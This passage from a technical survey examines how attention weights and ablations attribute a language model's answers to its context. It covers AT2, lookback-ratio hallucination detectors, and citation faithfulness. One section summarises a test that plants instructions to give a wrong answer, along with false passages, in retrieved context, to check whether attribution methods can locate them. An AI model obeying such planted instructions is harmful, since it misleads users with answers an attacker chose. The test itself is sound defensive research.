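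Ablating groups of heads is a stronger test. Removing the 50 heads selected by LOCOS reduced Qwen3-8B's retrieval score to zero. Random groups are a useful comparison. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from corrupted inputs, gives equal attention weights to random sets of four, six or all eight heads in a layer.

Blocking attention in a group of heads may still miss a head that compensates for them. A test of whether the model uses a token at all has to block attention to it in every head and layer, so that no other position can read from it. If the output still doesn't change, the model didn't need that token given the rest of the text, which may be because another passage supplied the same information.

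## Learning which heads to trust from ablations

Blocking attention to a token in every head and layer shows whether the model needed that token, but each test requires running the model, and every new response needs new tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2 ("Attribution with Attention") to run the tests once and reuse the results. The method uses ablations on a set of training examples to learn how much each head should count, then scores new responses from their attention weights alone.

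### Coefficients for heads instead of sentences

AT2 is a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates one aspect of a complicated model. AT2's formula predicts how probable a response would be with part of the context missing. ContextCite fits a separate surrogate for each response, using random ablations of the context. It uses lasso, a type of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and each sentence's coefficient is its score. These coefficients can't be reused for other responses, because the fourth sentence of one contract is unrelated to the fourth sentence of another.

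Heads, unlike sentences, stay the same from one text to the next, so AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head. The score of a piece of context s, for a response of n tokens, is:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell,h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in s} a^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}$$

If all the coefficients are equal, this is the plain average from the second section. Training starts from there and works as follows:

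1. Run the model on a complete example and pool each head's weights over every piece of context and over one sentence of the response.
2. Make 32 random ablations. Each one keeps or blocks every piece with a probability of one half, using a mask that applies to all heads and layers.
3. Record the probability p of the response sentence under each ablation, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
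4. Predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores τ of the pieces that stay.
5. Adjust the coefficients so that, on average over the training examples, the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds.

Step 3 converts probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, into numbers that can take any value and are more natural to predict with a sum.

In an invented example, two heads attend to three sentences, A, B and C. Head 1 gives the sentences weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and head 2 gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The response depends only on A, and its probability is 0.9 when A is kept and 0.1 when A is blocked. With equal coefficients for the two heads, A and C get the same score, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.69 with the log-odds over all eight ways of keeping or blocking the sentences. Coefficients of 1 for head 1 and 0 for head 2 raise the correlation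 to 0.97, and coefficients of 6 and −1 raise it to 0.99. Head 2 is informative even though it attends mostly to the wrong sentence, because subtracting its weights cancels the small score that head 1 gives to C.

AT2 is trained using a correlation, which is unaffected by scale. The training therefore treats a response that hardly changes under ablation the same as one that becomes a thousand times less probable, if the pattern across ablations is the same. As a result, AT2's scores can rank the pieces of one context, but their size doesn't show how much the response depended on the context as a whole.

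### What the training costs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained each version of AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about 64,000 forward passes. The same number of passes would be enough to fit separate surrogates for 2,000 responses at 32 ablations each, or for 250 responses at 256 each. Anyone who wants to explain a few dozen answers would do better to run the ablations directly. A service that attaches sources to every answer would soon save more computation than the training used, because AT2 scores a new response in less than half the time of one forward pass.

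The coefficients are specific to one model, so they have to be learned again for each new model. There doesn't seem to be a rule for guessing them. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients are in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B and in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, they are spread more evenly. This may be part of why the plain average does so poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. If the informative heads are in a few layers, the plain average consists mostly of other heads.

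### How well the scores predict ablations

The researchers compared AT2 with average attention, with gradients (summing the absolute values over each piece's tokens), and with a separate surrogate for each response, fitted on 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. They scored the methods by top-5 drop and LDS, using both single tokens and sentences as pieces. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarized news from CNN DailyMail and answered questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

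AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients. Even on Phi-3.5-mini, it was about as accurate as separate surrogates that used a substantial number of ablations. Coefficients learned from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself. This is useful because developers seldom know in advance what users will ask. However, Dolly's examples are also summaries, extracted facts and answers to questions about a text, so they were not very different from the tasks tested.

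In the football example, the statement to explain is that the kicker made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The match report gives nine distances, six of them for touchdown passes and runs. AT2, trained on Dolly, gave high scores to tokens related to the statement, and so did a surrogate fitted to this response with 256 ablations. The head with the largest coefficient attended to tokens that seemed very relevant, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to unrelated ones. The agreement with the ablations is better evidence than how relevant the highlighted words look. But both methods scored only the report, so neither could show whether the model copied "21" from its own previous sentence, which gave that number as the shortest.

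The separate surrogates are not a perfect standard for single tokens. In another example, Phi-3.5-mini had to identify which of two magazines closed first, *Right On!* or *Castle of Frankenstein*. It answered *Right On!*, although its own response said that magazine lasted until about 2011 and the other closed in 1975. AT2 gave high scores only to a few tokens at the start of the sentence about *Right On!*. The surrogate with 256 ablations gave high scores to dozens of tokens, many of them about unrelated magazines. When a context has far more tokens than there are ablations, a regression can't estimate many of the coefficients reliably. AT2 avoids this problem because it estimates only about a thousand numbers from 64,000 ablations.

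### Removing passages to improve the answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten the context. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, only two of which are needed. The researchers had a model answer with all the passages, kept those with the highest AT2 scores, and had it answer again using only those. On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by separate surrogates with 32 ablations. They used coefficients trained on HotpotQA, so this experiment doesn't test transfer.

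Discarding the passages changed the answers, so they must have had some influence. Their individual effects may have been small but added up. The gain is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than top-5 drop, because any method that finds passages relevant to the question would help, whether or not the model had used them in its first answer.

### Attribution to the model's own reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become part of the context for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call scoring these steps "thought attribution". They tested AT2 on this task with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, using DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about a paragraph, and survey questions about global issues. It again beat average attention and gradients and was comparable to separate surrogates, including when they trained it on a different set of problems,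 drawn from law, logic and mathematics.

One survey question asked how important it is for a country's future that religious minorities can practise freely. The model's answer mentioned social harmony, economic diversity and political stability. AT2 and the surrogate with 256 ablations both gave high scores to the two places where this list appears in the reasoning. Those scores are probably correct, but they explain little about how the model arrived at the list. Answers often restate the end of the reasoning, so a method that measures direct influence will tend to find the last summary.

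*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticizes methods that score the context separately for each output token and add up the results, because they leave out influence that passes through other generated tokens. This objection applies only partly to AT2. When its training blocks an early step of the reasoning, the vectors of all later steps change too, so the measured effect includes this indirect influence. But the words of the later steps stay fixed, even if the model would have written something else without the early step. AT2 also uses only the attention weights from the answer to the text before it.

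One remedy is to trace influence in stages, as *Tokengeist* (2026) does for conversations with AI agents. It finds the earlier turns that influenced a reply, then scores the context of each of those turns, and continues back to the original sources. In conversations from the TauBench benchmark, this raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87% on average when AT2 or average attention did the scoring. It also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% for a method that compares only the meaning of the texts, without using the model's internals. Much of the failure on long conversations therefore comes from scoring everything in one step, which better head coefficients would not fix.

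Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, returned to running ablations for each text. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes each step of a reasoning text in turn and measures the change in the log-probability of every later step. Scoring all pairs of steps in a 50-step text takes about 50 forward passes. They also tried a version that needs less computation, which sets the attention to a step to zero in a single layer and estimates the effect from there. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, they removed the highest-scoring steps and measured the total fall in log-probability, where a higher total is better. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the total was 216.7 for AttriCoT, 87.4 for the single-layer version and 111.4 for the single-layer version after extra training. This suggests that one layer's attention is not enough to estimate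 a step's effect well, though the experiment did not test AT2, which uses every layer.

### Where the answer comes from

AT2 shows that the weights of different heads, in the right combination, predict the effect of removing text. The weights alone aren't enough to determine that combination, so the researchers learned it from 64,000 runs in which they blocked parts of the context and recorded what happened. AT2 is therefore closer to an ablation method that stores its results in a reusable form, and its success doesn't justify judging what mattered by looking at an attention map.

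The coefficients also don't show which heads the model depends on. Suppose two heads attend to the same tokens, but only one affects the response. Their weights predict the effects of the ablations equally well, so training could give the larger coefficient to the head that has no effect. To find out whether a head matters, one would still have to ablate it.

It is also unclear whether attention weights are the best quantities to combine. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose them because the model already computes them, and they suggest that more accurate scores may need additional information. Vector norms are an obvious candidate. A head's coefficient can compensate for output that is usually weak, but it multiplies the weights on all positions equally, so it can't correct for a position with an unusually short value vector.

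### An independent test

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B in a setting where they knew which text should have caused the answer. They planted misleading text in the context, and a method had to find it among the rest. For three datasets, they inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five places in a long document, which they then cut into pieces of 100 words. For the other three, they added five false passages to a large collection from which a search program retrieved 50 passages per question. The table gives the share of each method's top five pieces that contained planted text:

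| Dataset | Planted text | Average attention | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | instruction | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| NarrativeQA | instruction | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| QMSum | instruction | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | false passages | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | false passages | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MS MARCO | false passages | 0.84 | 0.60 |

AT2 was clearly better on the first three datasets and clearly worse on the others. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why it did worse. One is that heads spread their attention when several passages could each produce the answer. For example, if five tokens have identical keys, a head can't give any of them more than a fifth of its attention. The other is that the important heads may differ between tasks.

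Spreading alone can't explain the reversal, because all six datasets had five planted copies and average attention faces the same problem. Differences between tasks are a better explanation. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues had evaluated AT2 on all three datasets where it lost here and found that coefficients learned from Dolly worked well, so the difference would have to be in the passages, not the questions.

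Passage length may also explain the difference. AT2's formula adds up the attention weights and so favours long pieces, whereas Wang and colleagues divided average attention by the length of each piece. This makes little difference when every piece has 100 words, but retrieved passages can vary in length. If the planted ones were shorter than the rest, AT2 was at a disadvantage unrelated to its coefficients. Dividing AT2's scores by length would show whether this was the cause.

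The test also measures something slightly different from reliance. If the context contains five false passages, removing one may hardly change the answer, but a method still scores higher in the table for finding all five. Finding them all is more useful to someone who wants to know where an error came from.

### Limits of a sum

AT2's predictions are sums of separate scores, so they can't express redundancy. Trinh and colleagues measured how sufficient and how necessary a passage was, using the one that the attribution method TokenShapley ranked highest for Llama 3 8B. That passage alone recovered 46% of the accuracy that the full context had added, but removing it from the full context lost only 6%. A single score per passage can't represent both results. AT2 learns its scores from the effects of removing passages, so it should also tend to give low scores to passages that repeat what the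 model learned in training.

Random ablations make redundancy hard to detect. If five passages state the same fact and each has an even chance of removal, at least one remains in 31 of 32 cases, so none of the five would appear to matter much.

During training, Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat every token as a separate piece, so each ablation blocks about half of the tokens in the context, scattered at random. A model may handle such fragments differently from a complete text with one sentence missing. Top-5 drop starts from the complete context, and the good results on it for sentences suggest that this difference is not a serious problem for the models they tested.

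AT2 has two further limits because it relies on attention weights. The weights at a given step are the same whichever token the program picks next, and layers with linear attention have no softmax weights to combine. *DeltaTrace* (2026) handles both softmax and linear attention layers. It takes the change in a response's log-probability when the context is masked and passes that change back through each operation in the network to the input tokens. Its scores are signed, so they can show that a word counted against the response.

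### Using labels or grammar instead of ablations

Other recent methods try to improve on averaged attention without learning coefficients from ablations. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) selects heads using 90 examples where the location of the evidence for the answer is known. The researchers replace the evidence with material from another document and keep the heads whose attention to that location falls most. Averaging the attention of these heads located evidence in long documents with text and images more accurately than prompting the same model for citations, and took 2.2 seconds instead of 15.7. The selection, which the paper calls causal, measures how the evidence affects a head's attention, not how that attention affects the answer, so the method is better suited to finding what supports an answer than what influenced it.

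Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, combine attention weights with grammar to find the evidence for an answer in the context. They average the weights across the heads of one layer just above the middle of the model. For each token of the answer, they keep only the two context tokens with the highest weights. The evidence for a phrase is all the context tokens kept for any of its tokens, except those isolated from the rest.

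The grammatical step addresses a weakness of models that read from left to right. Suppose an answer says that a company earned "one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively". At the word "one", the model has not yet written "2012", so its attention may not distinguish between the two years. A parser finds the verb that "one" belongs to, "earned", and collects the words that depend on it, leaving out the parallel items "two million dollars" and "2013". The method then adds the evidence for these collected words to the evidence for "one".

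Ding and colleagues tested whether the method chose the passage that human annotators had marked. They also removed the chosen passage and measured the fall in the log-probability of the phrase. With Qwen2 7B, the results on two datasets were:

| Method | QuoteSum, correct passage | VERI-GRAN, correct passage | QuoteSum, fall | VERI-GRAN, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 79.4% | 70.9% | 4.08 | 2.39 |
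| Attention and parsing | 93.3% | 84.6% | 6.17 | 3.48 |
| Random passage | not tested | not tested | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Passage with the largest fall | not tested | not tested | 6.41 | 4.03 |

The second pair of columns shows the top-1 drop. On QuoteSum, the method with parsing comes close to the maximum. This method needs no training and runs only the lower half of the model. Neither this paper nor the one on AT2 tests the other's method, and this paper's task is easier than most of AT2's, because the method chooses a whole passage and the answers in these datasets mostly repeat phrases from the documents word for word.

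Some of the additional evidence for "one" comes from attention at words the model wrote later, which can't have influenced that choice. Parsing improves the top-1 drop because it helps to identify the right passage, not because it recovers more of the original computation. Ding and colleagues also used the attention of Llama2 7B to explain answers by Qwen2, and the falls were 6.18 and 3.47, nearly identical to those with Qwen2's own attention. In these datasets, a different model that reads the same documents and answer can find the passage that matters just as well, so a score can have a high top-1 drop without reflecting the inner workings of the model it is meant to explain.

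## Attention to supplied documents, hallucination and the model's own memory

The scores described so far compare one passage or token with another. Attention can also be used to estimate how much a model draws on the supplied context as a whole, rather than on its own earlier words or what it learned in training. If total attention to the context is low, the answer may be ignoring the documents. Most researchers who compute such totals want to detect hallucinations rather than measure reliance.

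### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied errors that models make even though the context contains the right facts. They suspected that a model makes such errors when it attends too little to the context and too much to what it has just written. For each head, they compared the average weight on a context token with the average weight on a generated token. With N context tokens and n tokens generated so far, the lookback ratio is:

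$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{context}} a_{t,j}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{new}} a_{t,j}, \qquad \text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the average context token and the average generated token get the same weight. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each generated token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a span of text and trained a logistic regression on the results. The regression multiplies each average by a learned coefficient and turns the sum into a probability that the span is correct. The training data were the model's own news summaries (1,000, about half of them correct) and answers to questions (2,655, 68% of them correct), in which GPT-4o had marked the errors.

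The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct span a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares the lookback ratios with a classifier that reads the model's internal vectors at layer 28:

| Trained on | Tested on | Spans | Lookback ratios | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | marked in advance | 0.912 | 0.914 |
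| Questions | Summaries | marked in advance | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Summaries | Summaries | marked in advance | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Summaries | Questions | marked in advance | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Questions | Summaries | windows of 8 tokens | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries | Questions | windows of 8 tokens | 0.660 | 0.588 |

The first four rows are the easy case because someone has already marked where each error begins and ends. A detector in normal use has to check fixed windows of text, and scores for fixed windows on a new task were much closer to chance.

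Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to choose between continuations. The model wrote eight candidates of eight tokens each, and they kept the one the detector scored best. This raised the share of correct summaries on another news dataset, XSum, from 49.0% to 58.6%. The detector can't choose between single tokens, because the attention weights at a step are the same whichever token comes next.

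The claim that the detector transfers between models attracted the most interest. Llama-2-13B has more heads (1,600) than the 7B model, so the researchers ran both on the same text and fitted a linear map from the larger model's ratios to the smaller one's. The 7B detector scored between 0.735 and 0.806 on the 13B model, compared with 0.840 to 0.933 for detectors trained on the 13B model itself.

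That result has not held up beyond closely related models. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, computed the ratios for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. This is to be expected, because head numbers within a layer are arbitrary. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth, lookback ratios had an average AUROC of 0.515, or 0.571 after similar heads were matched up. The probabilities the model gave its own tokens did better, at 0.598. Their own detector, which gives the same output however the heads in a layer are ordered, reached 0.694, or 0.656 without those probabilities. Attention maps therefore seem to contain a signal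 that different models share, but it isn't tied to particular head numbers.

### How the length of the answer changes the numbers

The lookback ratio uses averages because, as with decoder-only translation, the source's raw share of attention tends to fall as the output grows, even if removing the source would do equal damage at every point. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 1,000-token document and the answer so far, the document's share drops from 99% after 10 tokens of answer to 50% after 1,000.

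Averaging fixes this for a head with even attention, whose lookback ratio is always 0.5. But many heads attend mostly to recent text. Take a second head that always gives half of its attention to the document and half to the last few tokens of the answer:

| Tokens of answer so far | Even head, raw share | Even head, lookback ratio | Half-and-half head, raw share | Half-and-half head, lookback ratio |
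|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the second head, the raw share stays constant while the lookback ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.50, because the formula divides the same weight on recent tokens by a growing n. Since neither measure is right for both heads, comparing an early and a late sentence of the same answer is unsafe with either, unless one knows how the head normally behaves at those two positions. It is safer to compare two models, or two versions of a prompt, at the same position and with the same number of tokens.

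Attention sinks can also inflate the lookback ratio, because the formula counts everything before the answer as context, including the first token. If the even head gave 0.6 of its attention to the first token and spread the rest evenly, its ratio would be above 0.7, even though every other token in the document would get no more attention than a token in the answer.

### Predicting errors and measuring reliance

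A hallucination detector learns from labels that mark answers as right or wrong, and these labels don't measure whether the model relied on its context. As noted in the first section, a model can rely on a passage and misread it, or answer correctly from memory. A good measure of reliance has to score the misreading above the correct answer from memory, which is the opposite of the ranking a good detector has to give.

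In the detector that Chuang and colleagues trained, more attention to the context predicted a correct answer for heads with positive coefficients, as they had expected, but an error for heads with negative ones. A detector that used only the 100 heads with the most negative coefficients, and was trained on summaries, had an AUROC of 0.730 on questions, almost the same as the 0.744 from the 100 most positive. Chuang and colleagues conjecture, perhaps rightly, that the negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself and so ought to attend to the answer. Since attention to the context raises the detector's output through some heads and lowers it through others, one can't read that output as an amount of context use.

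A classifier can detect errors using any pattern that accompanies them. If errors were more common late in long summaries, the half-and-half head above would help to detect them only because its ratio reflects the answer's length. Good detection would then not show whether the model had used the document.

### Separate scores for context and memory

A model can also fail by attending to the right passage and then overriding it with something it learned in training. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure the two influences separately. Their context score starts from the 10% of tokens in the retrieved passages that get the most attention from a head. It averages the final-layer vectors x of those tokens and compares the average with the final-layer vector of the token being scored:

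$$E_{\ell,h} = \cos\big(\bar{x}_{\text{attended}},\ x_n\big)$$

The memory score concerns the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. At each layer, Sun and colleagues turn the vector before and after the feed-forward block into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final vector, and measure how far the two distributions differ:

$$P_\ell = \text{JSD}\big(q(x^{\text{before}}_\ell),\ q(x^{\text{after}}_\ell)\big)$$

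JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones, while the feed-forward blocks in late layers had higher memory scores for the hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues then tested interventions on truthful responses. Adding noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy lowered the response's probability much more than the same noise in other heads did. Amplifying the late feed-forward blocks had a similar effect.

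They found that copying heads sometimes neglected the relevant text, but more often the heads attended to it and the model lost the information afterwards. In the second case, an attention map would look normal despite the error.

The context score uses attention only to select tokens from the context, then measures their cosine similarity to the generated token. If a model answers from memory and the passage states the same fact, the generated token will probably resemble the passage, and the score will be high even though the model did not rely on it. The memory score can likewise be high when the model is relying on the context, because a feed-forward block may change the prediction by processing information the attention heads have just retrieved. Sun and colleagues call the two scores proxies.

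Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, applied a similar approach to citations that point to a document which doesn't support the claim. They took four measurements at the digit of a citation such as "[Source: 1]":

- the cosine between the digit's final vector and an average of the documents' final vectors, weighted by attention
- the attention weight on the first token, which usually acts as a sink
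- the length of the vector that each feed-forward block adds
- the cosine between what the attention block adds and what the feed-forward block adds

The experiments used two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, to generate long reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model to label the citations. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.715 and 0.737. The reported 37.5% improvement over earlier work compares 0.737 with 0.536, the result for ReDeEP's scores with one type of classifier. With another type, ReDeEP's scores reached 0.613 on the same model, and perplexity, which needs only the output probabilities, reached 0.670. The improvement over these two results is smaller than 37.5%.

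Dassen and colleagues also object that ReDeEP's context score covers the whole prompt, including instructions and the attention sink. The formula in the ReDeEP paper covers only the retrieved passages, so they may be referring to the code.

The two papers' findings on memory conflict, because feed-forward activity accompanied errors in ReDeEP and correct citations in FACTUM. Both findings may be right, since ReDeEP measured changes in the predicted word over whole responses, while FACTUM measured the length of a vector at a single digit, where there is hardly a fact to recall. Correct citations also came with more attention to the first token, which leaves less for everything else, so a simple measure of attention to the documents could easily have been lower for correct citations than for incorrect ones. In the 8B model, the alignment between the digit and the attended text was higher for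 correct citations with one classifier's features, lower with another's and no different with the third's.

### Attention after training with documents

Comparing two versions of one model avoids some of these difficulties. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) proposed that a model trained with useful documents in its context learns to depend on documents and stores less in its parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them were from the question's field.

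They then tested the models with documents that supported the correct answer, with documents that supported a wrong one, and with no documents. Models trained with eight relevant documents did best when the documents were helpful. They did worse than the other models when given no documents, and misleading documents hurt them more. These results are evidence of reliance in the sense used here, because they come from removing and altering the context.

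To see whether attention had changed too, Uzunoglu and colleagues added up each head's weights on the document tokens, averaged the sum over the answer tokens and the test questions, and took the highest value among the heads of each layer:

$$M_\ell = \max_h\ \operatorname{mean}_t \sum_{j \in \text{documents}} a^{(\ell,h)}_{t,j}$$

Models trained with relevant documents had higher values than models trained on the questions alone, mostly in the middle layers. Both read the same documents, so differences in context length can't explain the gap.

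The maximum across heads is suitable for testing whether any head specializes in reading the documents, but it ignores the other heads (see the second section). The head with the highest value may also differ before and after training. If the documents open the prompt, the maximum may come from a head that attends to the attention sink. Here the conclusion rests on the behavioural result, and the attention result agrees with it.

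In a further experiment, fine-tuning only the attention blocks made the models gain more from helpful documents and lose more from misleading ones. Fine-tuning only the feed-forward blocks made them better at answering without documents.

### Substituting a false value

All of these measures have trouble when the model has already memorized what the documents say, because the output is the same whichever source it came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, separate the sources by making them disagree, a method they call counterfactual value substitution. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it throughout the passages with a false one and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the context, and if it repeats the original, it used its memory. They exclude cases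 where the value also appears in the question or the new answer contains neither value.

For example, when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of them.

The main test used 800 questions with five retrieved passages each. The second column of the table gives the share of decided claims that came from memory:

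| Model | From memory | Leave-one-out AUROC | Token-level contrast AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.667 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 0.640 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 0.557 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 0.541 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 0.616 | 0.697 |

These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. The standard substitution moved a year by 18 to 40 years. With a shift of 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, and with a shift of 120 to 200 years it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Abbas and colleagues therefore say they measure resistance to contradicting evidence, which matches the source of the answer only when the false value is believable. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but also mentioned the true one and objected that the source looked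 wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as use of the context. Human annotators checked the protocol's labels and disputed 20 of them. In 18 of those cases, the protocol attributed the claim to the context and the annotators attributed it to memory. Many of the 18 were answers in which the model had objected to the source.

Such experiments are sensitive to details of their setup. In the first version, the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this mistake lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

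### What these results say about ablation

The other columns of the table show how well two scores identified the claims from memory. Leave-one-out, which removes each passage in turn and measures the fall in the claim's probability, scored between 0.541 and 0.667. ContextCite, tested on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 ablations per claim, scored 0.507. The token-level contrast removes the whole context and measures how the model's uncertainty changes at the disputed value. It did considerably better, partly because most words in a sentence don't depend on the disputed fact, so including them dilutes the difference.

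Even that contrast mostly detects whether the model already knew the true value. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the true value without context for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Among those 220 claims, the AUROC was only 0.651.

Earlier sections judged attention against ablation, but ablation is an incomplete measure of reliance when the model already knows the answer. Suppose a model knows that the first iPhone came out in 2007 and is given a passage that gives the same date. The model still writes 2007 if we delete the passage, but it writes 1967 if we change the date in the passage to 1967. Deletion suggests that the model didn't rely on the passage, while substitution suggests that it did. The results differ because deletion tests whether the model needed the passage, and substitution tests whether the passage or the model's memory determines the answer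 when they conflict. When both sources support an answer, a claim about reliance has to specify which of these it means. The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score measure only whether the model needed the passage.

As described in the first section, Trinh and colleagues used attribution scores to guess which passages a model had learned in fine-tuning, with results close to chance. They assumed that the model had memorized any relevant passage whose removal had little effect.

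Part of that failure comes from the test's design. The test included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, and all six passages attached to each question were relevant to it. When the model already knows the answer, removing any passage may change little, even if the model has never seen that passage before. A score for whether the model needed a passage therefore can't be expected to reveal whether the passage was in the training data.

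Neither study tested attention scores. The four methods that Trinh and colleagues chose (ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM) don't use attention weights, and Abbas and colleagues list methods based on attention or internal vectors as cited but not run. Their results don't show whether attention would fail or do better. AT2 would probably have the same problem, since it learns its coefficients from ablations. One possible advantage of raw attention is that it describes the run that produced the answer rather than a hypothetical one, as deletion does. The classifiers that Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained on internal vectors also suggest that a model contains information about the source of its answers. But a head may attend to a date in the document that the model would have produced anyway, and its weight is the same whether or not the model needed the document.

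### Heads that read and heads that remember

A total of attention to the context also assumes that heads which attend to the context bring information from it. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, found that some heads mainly contribute facts from the model's parameters. They used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Voita and colleagues had applied to translation, to measure each head's contribution R to an answer. They then compared two situations:

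$$D_h = \operatorname{mean}\big(R_h \mid \text{false answer, taken from an edited passage}\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(R_h \mid \text{true answer, no passage}\big)$$

The 100 heads with the highest D are "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are "parametric heads". In Llama-3.1-8B, some in-context heads in the middle layers process the instructions, while others in later layers retrieve the answer from the text.

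Ablation supported the division, since removing the in-context heads mainly hurt answers to questions with a passage, and removing the parametric heads mainly hurt answers to questions without one. Removing random heads made almost no difference. The heads were identified using one dataset of questions, but removing them had similar effects on another. Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads selected by their attention weights, so selecting by attention weight includes many heads that matter less.

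Parametric heads are a problem for any measure based on a share of attention because they also attend to positions in the text. A head that attends to "Uganda" in a passage might add "Kampala" to the prediction because its value and output matrices encode that association, even if the passage never mentions the capital. The measure would count that weight as attention to the document, even though deleting the passage might barely change the prediction if the question also names Uganda.

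The classification is less clear-cut than the names suggest. It sorts heads by a difference between averages, so a head that contributes strongly in both situations has a D near zero and belongs to neither group. Kahardipraja and colleagues also counted only positive contributions, which leaves out heads that suppress an answer.

### How a model decides to cite

People who want to know where an answer came from often look at its citations instead. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, give a possible explanation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and told it to cite only when it used the document.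 Then they copied internal vectors from one run into the other and measured how far this moved the model's preference between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{irrelevant}}}{\Delta_{\text{relevant}} - \Delta_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Here Δ is the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop. A score of 1 means the copied vector fully restored the citation.

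The decision to cite the document seemed to begin with matching names. When the document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asked for the capital of Uganda, early layers marked "Uganda" in the question as mentioned in the document. Copying the vector at that word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both. Many heads and feed-forward blocks in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no single component could produce a citation alone.

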